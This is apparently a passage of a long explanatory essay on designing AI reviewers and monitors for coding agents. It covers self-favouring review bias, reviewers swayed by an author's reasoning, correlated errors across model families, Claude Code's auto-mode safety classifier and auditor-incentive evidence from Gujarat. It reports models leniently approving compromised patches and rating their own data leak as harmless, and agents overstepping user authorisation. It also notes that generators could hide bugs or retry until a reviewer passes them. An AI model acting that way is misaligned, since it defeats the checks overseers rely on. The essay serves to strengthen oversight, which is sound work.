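On the SWE-bench patches, AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated a patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response. This means the reviewer misranked about one pair of patches in 100 in a fresh conversation, and 8 to 11 in 100 when the work was presented as its own.

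Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, which narrowed the gap between them and lowered AUROC. A higher pass mark would therefore reject more correct patches along with the incorrect ones. If ratings had risen equally for all patches, AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have fixed the problem by raising the pass mark.

In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve a compromised patch when it appeared as their own work. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

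In a fresh conversation, telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference to its ratings. Its average ratings usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Deleting "you wrote this" from a prompt will therefore achieve little if the patch is still in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating and found no consistent change in its bias.

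The bias was usually much weaker when the work came from somebody else. With patches that another model had written, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the format presented them as the reviewer's own. The convenient way to test reviewers, running them all on one fixed set of good and bad patches, therefore hides the bias, because most of those patches come from people or other models. A team could measure 0.99, set its pass mark accordingly and then get 0.89 in production. Its estimate of s in the formula from the first section would be too high. The team can avoid this by having the reviewer write some of the test patches and judge them in the same conversation format that production uses.

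The experiment's AUROC figures come only from the code-correctness task, where tests could establish which patches worked. The bias did not appear for every model in every setting, and in the computer-use scenarios, some of it appeared even when the action came from another source. The tasks were short, while real coding agents can work for hours. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect could be larger or smaller in current ones.

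Research on self-correction has found something similar. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models correct an error in their own output as readily as the same error from an outside source. It reports a shortfall, which it calls a blind spot, of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% across 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors but did not check for them unprompted. This need not conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning did not help, because "Wait" interrupts a model in the middle of an answer, whereas they asked for ratings of finished work.

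Self-review can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. Models may also favour text from their own model family, and starting a fresh conversation would not necessarily prevent this.

### What the author's reasoning does to the reviewer

A reviewer in a fresh conversation may still see the generator's explanation of why its work is right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges answers either alone or with the reasoning behind them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 23.2% of a set of factual questions correctly. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, acting as judge, accepted about half of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and about 86% when it also saw the reasoning.

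Stronger judges reacted differently. Seeing the reasoning mostly made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from about 29% to 8%, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from about 9% to 44%. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers in the set were wrong. In a pipeline where most work is correct, the same change would do more harm than good.

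On easy school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were correct, the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning. But it would have scored 94% by accepting every answer, and it did accept nearly all of them, including about 87% of the wrong ones.

The judges also responded to how well the reasoning read. When the researchers put four true but irrelevant statements before the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, even though the answers hadn't changed. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger generator, all the judges accepted more answers, probably because its wrong answers came with more plausible explanations. The judges had to give a verdict immediately, so a reviewer with time to check each claim might be harder to mislead.

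Anthropic designed the reviewer in Claude Code's "auto mode" around this concern. This reviewer is a second model, the classifier, which decides whether potentially risky commands may run so that the user does not have to approve each one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes everything the agent wrote in its own words, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes command results, because a web page or file could contain a prompt injection.

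Anthropic also tried other versions of the classifier. Including the agent's messages and the results of commands made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A version that saw only the commands caught the most, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and because it added the messages and results at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the decline came from the messages.

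The version of the classifier that Anthropic released blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user might have said "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. The classifier already had the user's words, so adding the agent's interpretation of them would probably not have helped.

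### Reviewing from a fresh context

The obvious remedy is to give the reviewer a new conversation that contains only the task, the artefact (the patch, proof or plan under review) and the tests. For the timestamp patch from the first section, the reviewer would get the original bug report, the changed code and the ability to run the full test suite, but not the agent's summary, its reasons for choosing this fix or its statement that all tests pass.

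The reviewer should get the task description from whoever originally set the task. When one agent delegates to another, its instruction looks to the second agent like a user's request. A reviewer that sees only this instruction will assume the job is authorised, even if no person asked for it. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when an agent delegates work, while the user's original messages are still visible, and again when the results come back.

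*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared fresh and same-session review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and five errors were then deliberately planted in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real.

| What the reviewer had | F1 |
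|---|---|
| Fresh session with the artefact only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the artefact and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after seeing the first | 21.7% |

A fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance. The single same-session review found slightly more of the planted errors (28.3% against 27.1% for the fresh session) but also reported more problems that weren't there.

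The study is small, and language may have affected the scores because the fresh-session reviews were in English and the original-session reviews were in Korean. Song first reported that fresh review beat all three alternatives, but withdrew this after finding that the records for one run were unreliable and that the advantage over two of them came from a single run. Fresh-session reviews of the paper's own draft found 25 errors, yet the first published version still contained the false claim that the ranking held in every run.

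Song's results also don't support including the original request, since reviewers who had it scored lower than those who saw only the artefact. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a reader could spot most of the planted errors without knowing what the user had asked for. A reviewer of real patches also needs the request to catch a patch that works but solves the wrong problem.

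Khullar and colleagues therefore provide much better evidence for fresh contexts than Song does. They kept the work constant, used ten models and found large effects on some tasks. But they measured ratings, and a better rating does not guarantee that the reviewer will find a specific bug or that anyone will fix it. A fresh context is still a sensible default, because it takes little effort and the evidence that it does harm is weak.

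### When the reviewer needs the author's reasons

A reviewer needs the task's history to understand some mistakes and some apparent mistakes. Suppose the timestamp patch keeps a strange old date format in one function because the agent learned, from a message halfway through the task, that a customer's billing system depends on it. A reviewer who sees only the code may mistake the format for a bug, and the agent might then break the billing system by changing the format.

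Anthropic's classifier has this problem too. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it, because it isn't given the results of any lookups. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the results helps the classifier resist prompt injections.

Reviewers can get more facts without getting the generator's opinion of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company strengthened the classifier after outside testers found attacks that got past it. The company mainly gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on the testers' synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Similarly, in breast screening, a second reader who doesn't know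 the first reader's decision can still compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones.

For the billing system, the orchestrator could therefore give the reviewer the customer's original message or access to the billing code. Either is better than the agent's statement that "the old format is required".

Sometimes only the generator can explain why it did something, such as rejecting a simpler fix. In that case, it is better for the reviewer to record a verdict before reading the explanation. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends this order for medicines. The second nurse compares the dose with the original prescription and looks at the first nurse's check only after finishing. The reviewer can still change its verdict, but the first one stays on record, so a person can see which objections it dropped after reading the explanation. A team can also require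 the reviewer to cite something it has checked for itself before withdrawing an objection.

This order is most useful when a false alarm would have serious consequences and the explanation contains claims the reviewer can verify. It adds little when running the tests would settle the question, or when the reviewer has so little information about the task that its first verdict would be a guess. A reviewer with so little information needs more evidence before it makes any judgment.

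None of these experiments had a model give a blind verdict and then read the author's reasons, so the benefit for AI is a guess based on the separate findings. Once a model has recorded a verdict in its own earlier turn, it may also defend a mistaken objection, just as a generator defends a bad patch. A team could avoid this by giving the artefact, the first verdict and the author's reply to another reviewer in a fresh conversation, but this amounts to arbitration and requires another review.

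## Do two AI models make the same mistakes?

Two AI models often make the same mistakes, even if different companies built them. Starting a fresh conversation stops a model from treating the work as its own, but a second copy of the model that produced the work still has the same gaps in its knowledge. A model from another family usually catches more if it is about as capable.

### How shared errors weaken a check

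Let p be the share of items the generator gets wrong and q the share the reviewer misjudges. Their correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is 0 if the two err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. Both err on this share of items:

pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation.

Suppose p and q are both 10%. If ρ is 0, both models err on the same 1% of items, so the reviewer catches 90% of the generator's errors. If ρ is 0.5, both err on the same 5.5% of items, and the reviewer catches only 45%. The reviewer misjudges one item in ten in either case, but the correlated reviewer makes more of its mistakes on items the generator also got wrong. You can therefore infer little about s, the share of the generator's errors that a reviewer flags, from the reviewer's overall accuracy.

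When the two models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the reviewer catches a fraction (1−p)(1−ρ) of the other model's errors. If both error rates are 10%, each 0.1 increase in correlation lowers the share caught by nine percentage points.

### How often models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one on the model-sharing site HuggingFace (349 models) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models). When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

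This figure differs from ρ because it ignores how often both models are wrong. But it matters for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the generator's. Such a reviewer flags a problem when the two answers differ, even if both are wrong, but misses a mistake that both models make. Random picking is also a weak baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the same tests would probably share mistakes too.

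Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about five points more than an average pair on HuggingFace and about 13.5 points more on Helm.

Buying from two companies does not guarantee two different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

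Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Simply counting how often models match would suggest this even if it weren't true, because accurate models match on every question they both get right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, we expect both to be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The standard correction subtracts this expected match from the observed one, then divides by the largest possible difference. If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. For equally accurate models, this number equals ρ.

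Goel and colleagues refined the correction by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model assigns to each option instead of only its top choice. Similarity still rose with capability. Wrong answer keys could explain part of the rise. Good models will be marked wrong together whenever the key is wrong, and as their real errors disappear, these questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

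*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates ρ more directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and their majority view counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models. If a generator and a reviewer each had an error rate of 10% and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, the reviewer would catch about 55% of the generator's errors.

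Some overlap in errors is inevitable because some items are hard for everybody. However, when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items that people had found about equally hard, the correlation fell to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the overlap. Human annotators' errors overlapped much less than the models' did, but the comparison favours the humans because their own majority defined the right answer. If all the models read a sentence more strictly than most people do, that counts as a shared error.

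### Forecasts share an outcome as well as mistakes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation between two models' errors, averaging 0.77. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro contrasts this correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

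The contrast with humans doesn't hold up. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose two people who have never met forecast whether a fair coin will land heads, and one says 45% while the other says 55%. Both forecasts will be too low if it lands heads, by 0.55 and 0.45, and too high if it lands tails. If each person's forecasts over many such coins were typically off by ten percentage points from 50%, in unrelated directions, the correlation between their errors would be 0.96, only because both people were forecasting the same coins and not because they shared any mistakes.

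Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for error that no forecaster could have avoided. The average squared error was 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd and between 0.161 and 0.183 for the models. If all of the crowd's error was unavoidable, models whose avoidable mistakes were completely unrelated would still show a correlation of about 0.5. Removing the unavoidable error leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' avoidable mistakes. This is only an approximation, partly because the models may have seen some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks, although excluding them hardly changed the 0.77 correlation.

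The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so it can't show that people would have done better on these. People's errors on the same questions, calculated the same way, would also have a correlation well above zero. The models seem to share many mistakes, but 0.77 is the wrong number to use as ρ for code review, where the patch is already right or wrong when the reviewer reads it.

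### Judges favour models like themselves

Shared mistakes also affect the scores that models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar each pair of models was by comparing their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

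Better models might deserve higher scores and also resemble the judges more, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The link between similarity and scores weakened but remained significant for every judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

A judge model can favour related models without recognising their output. If it makes the same mistake as the generator, it will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underestimated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect.

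A model that favours its own writing may also favour that of its siblings, so using a sibling as the reviewer may not remove the bias. In *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, GPT-5.6-Sol scored some of its own family's writing higher than human ratings would predict. Compared with texts from other families, the excess was 0.45 for its own texts and 0.52 for its siblings' texts, and the gap between these two figures was well within chance. The favouritism appeared in only one of the comparisons, and correcting for it did not change the overall ranking of models.

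### Separately written programs fail together

Software engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a system built from three mediocre programs can be very reliable.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million simulated inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed, but the others tended to fail on the same inputs, far more often than they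 would have if their failures were independent.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually and tested too little, and that experiments at UCLA, their own university, had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The later UCLA study had counted identical faults in the code but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated.

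Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. A NASA-led group, including one of the critics, ran the same analysis on 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce the overlap, but they had no experiment to show it. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom had been one of the critics, still described the question as debatable.

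Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only one or two.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used five coding agents running 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 inputs expected by chance. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. This mistake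 appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in all three programming languages.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one bad program, which the other two could outvote. But nearly a third of the possible groups of three still failed at least once, because two of their members shared a bug.

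*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of variety, using twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. When three solutions came from the same model, voting gave 27% of the improvement it would have given if the solutions had failed independently. Mixing models raised this to 44%. Mixing programming languages helped less, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

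In this study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, whereas Goel and Kim found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the weaker models made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and that the stronger ones avoided them. They did not test the largest models, so we don't know whether the best coding models are growing more alike. Counting failed tests can also make solutions look more varied than they are. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had taken the same faulty shortcut.

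### Review by another model family

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that answer the same question separately. Reviewing is a different task, and a model may detect an error in an answer it reviews even if it would have made the same error itself.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewing directly, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The gain from review was the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For the most recent models, the gain was smallest for self-review, larger within a family and largest across families.

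This measure exaggerates the disadvantage of self-review for strong models. If a model is right 90% of the time, reviewing its own answers can't raise its accuracy by more than ten percentage points, whereas a weaker model's answers leave more room for improvement. Strong reasoning models may also gain little because they have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

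The rate at which reviewers accepted wrong answers avoids the first of these problems. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families. Across pairs of different models, reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

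*SynthAVE* (2026) used AI models as judges to check product data for online shops. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If a generator and reviewer had those correlations and each had an error rate of 10%, the reviewer would catch 42% of the errors from a model in its own family and 59% of those from a model in another. That is a useful gain, but a reviewer whose errors were independent of the generator's would catch 90%.

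In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had other companies' models review the Claude-written work from the fresh-session experiment. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came within about four percentage points of the mixed pair, a gap that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than the Claude pair largely because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer than Claude.

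There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Language is again a problem, because the scoring program looked for Korean keywords and most of these Claude reviews were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit. The 56.7% was also the highest result for any mixed pair. Other mixed pairs scored 44.7% or more, while pairs of Claude reviews scored between 30.0% and 42.7%.

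Claude appears to have planted the errors on instruction. A different model might have a larger advantage in catching mistakes that Claude makes unprompted.

Reviewing models from other companies also raise their own false alarms. At least 9% of these seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of that group claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer trained before a software library's latest release could object to correct code for the same reason.

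### Checks of another kind

None of these studies changed a model's training data while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much different data would help by itself. Companies also rarely publish their training data in enough detail for a customer to choose a reviewer based on it.

Running the code changes a review more than switching models does. A test passes or fails however convincing the patch looks, but whoever writes the test can share the programmer's blind spots. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. The risk of shared blind spots is even greater when the model that wrote the code also writes the tests.

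Random tests avoid the author's assumptions, but they can miss rare bugs. A bug that affects 400 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests, so it isn't surprising that programs with the circle mistake passed the entry tests in Ron and colleagues' experiment. The researchers exposed the mistake by running a million inputs and comparing the results with those of a trusted program, which most software teams lack.

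A proof checker is stricter still, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows. But it doesn't check whether the statement proved is the one the user wanted, and a model can make mistakes when translating the user's request into formal language. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests a partial remedy, having models write the specification in two formal languages and comparing the results. On one set of tasks, when both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second set, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using different languages removed some shared misunderstandings but left most of them.

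These checks work best when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from review on mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku than on factual questions. A reviewer can check a finished Sudoku by looking at the rows, columns and boxes, but it usually has to know an obscure fact already to check it. A reviewer that can look up the original source therefore has an advantage on factual claims over one that relies on memory.

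### A different reviewer or a better one?

A reviewer from another model family helps only if it is good enough. In Song's experiment, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than a fresh copy of Claude. Nogueira and colleagues' best pair of models solved 97% of problems, counting only solutions that had passed a basic screen, while the best single model solved 98%. Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this, since Kohli's nine judges together did no better than the best of them, except for a negligible gain on one dataset.

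The correlation formula shows the trade-off between a reviewer's accuracy and its independence. Suppose the generator is wrong 10% of the time, and its twin misjudges 10% of items with a correlation of 0.5. The twin would catch 45% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct patches. An outsider that misjudges 30% of items with a correlation of 0.1 would catch 56% of the errors but wrongly flag 28% of the correct patches. If the outsider's correlation were 0.3, it would catch only 29% of the errors and still raise many more false alarms than the twin.

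The best reviewer is usually the strongest available model from a different family than the generator, along with tests or a proof checker wherever the task allows. If the generator is much better than any outside model, a fresh copy of it may work better, along with tests that someone else wrote.

A team can also measure the overlap in its own work. It can collect patches in which its generator introduced bugs that surfaced only after merging, mix them with patches that turned out to be sound, and give them all to each candidate reviewer. The share of bad patches a reviewer flags shows what it would add to the existing checks, and the share of sound patches it flags is its false-alarm rate. The sample will leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, so the result will probably be somewhat optimistic.

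## Does it matter who appoints, pays and edits the reviewer?

A capable reviewer whose blind spots differ from the generator's can still pass bad work if the party under review controls the reviewer. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors there became about 80% less likely to falsely report that pollution was legal after factories stopped choosing and paying them and other engineers started checking the auditors' readings. There seems to be no comparable trial of AI reviewers. Human evaluators have begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies choose them and can cut evidence from what the evaluators publish.

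### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Under the standard rules, the factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

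Under the standard rules, the regulator recertifies each audit team every two years, a team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and the average factory paid about 24,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

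The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the standard ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings they would cover.
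4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants audited under the standard rules, without warning the auditors. In 29% of these cases, the auditor had reported pollution as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than one that looks too good.

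Under the new rules, the rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors also reported readings more honestly. Under the standard rules, their readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the new rules closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The researchers still found the improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check their work, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

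The plants then cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules, with most of the reduction in the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

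More checking doesn't always have this effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the trial's funders, describes a second experiment that doubled government inspections from about two a year to four. The inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty. Their analysis was preliminary, and the estimated fall of 0.1 standard deviations doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

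### Which part of the reform did the work?

The trial can't separate the effects of the new rules, because every plant under them got the whole package. The exception is the accuracy pay, which was added later, but the evidence that it improved reporting further is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still choose their auditors, back-checks do little, because an auditor known for leniency keeps getting hired. If auditors get a higher fee but no back-checks, factories can still pay them on the side for a good report. If auditors are randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they can't afford to take the measurements.

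This is an inference rather than a result, but one of the paper's estimates suggests that higher pay alone did not make auditors honest. Doing the audit properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old average. A typical auditor who switched to honest work therefore earned slightly less per audit. The new fee made honest auditing affordable, but auditors must have had some other reason to do it.

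Back-checks are a good candidate explanation, even at a rate of 20%. If each visit has a one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of getting at least one. Auditors faced no penalty for inaccuracy in the first year, but they may have expected to lose future work if they were caught.

The standard rules also required rotation, a safeguard that reformers often recommend. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. That did not prevent the false reports, since a factory that had to drop one lenient auditor could hire another.

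### Accountants and credit raters

Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, much as Gujarat's factories do. Critics of this arrangement worry about the audit fee, the consulting work an audit firm may hope to sell to the same client, and the familiarity that grows over years of working together.

American lawmakers have mostly left the first and third alone. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It also created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies and can fine those auditors. Three former heads of the country's securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but it did not become law. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

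The clearest financial evidence cited here comes from credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Neither study is an experiment, so the companies or debt products may have differed in other ways. But the second study suggests that separating reviewers from the business side can help even when both have the same employer.

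Some researchers doubt that incentives can fix the problem. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results count against the strong version of this claim, since the same firms reported more truthfully under one set of rules than under the other. A weaker version could still be true, because random assignment also broke up many of the old relationships between auditors and clients.

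Rotation also has a drawback, because a new auditor knows less about the client's business and may miss things its predecessor would have spotted. Most of the case for rotation doesn't apply to an AI reviewer, since a model doesn't become attached to the agent whose patches it reviews. A team that replaced its reviewer every few months would lose the instructions it had tuned for the old model and gain little, unless the generator had learned to exploit the old reviewer's weaknesses.

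### Who controls an AI reviewer?

An AI generator that chooses its own reviewer, or belongs to a product that does, is like a factory that chooses its own auditor. As the first section described, Copilot usually reviews Copilot's patches. Goel and colleagues found that judge models give higher marks to models like themselves, so a product that picks its own model as reviewer may get a lenient one without anybody intending it. But that finding is about scores, and no study seems to have taken the choice of reviewer away from a coding product and then counted the bugs that got through.

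Random assignment from a pool of reviewers is therefore only a proposal. Generators would have a harder time adapting to any one reviewer, but a difficult patch could also go to a weak reviewer. In Gujarat, the regulator had certified every auditor in the draw. A software team would likewise have to test each reviewer before adding it to the pool.

A development team that pays for an AI review service can cancel it for objecting too often, just as a factory could drop a strict auditor. That gives the company selling the service a reason to make it object less, though the objections that disappear may be false alarms. Nobody seems to have measured whether this pressure removes more false alarms or more valid objections. One remedy, also untested, is to let the people who deal with failures, such as a security team, pay for the service and choose its settings.

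Instructions are easier to protect. The reviewer can read them from code the team has already accepted, so a patch can't change the rules for its own review. Exclusions, such as a rule to ignore machine-written branches, should need approval from someone outside the team whose work they exempt. These steps take little effort, and the reasons for them follow from how the tools work, but there are no figures on how many bad patches they stop.

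Resubmitting a patch until the reviewer approves it is the closest equivalent to a company shopping for an auditor. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad patches and judges each attempt independently. A bad patch has a 10% chance of passing on the first attempt, but a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten. In practice, a model's verdicts on the same patch will often agree, which lowers the chances for repeated attempts. However, a generator that reads the reviewer's objections can raise its chance of approval, either by fixing the bug or by making it harder to see.

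The orchestrator can limit the problem with retrying by capping the number of attempts and keeping every verdict, so that a pass on the sixth try doesn't look like a pass on the first. It can also require the reviewer to confirm that the new version answers the earlier objection. Asking several reviewers and accepting the work if any one of them passes it creates the same problem.

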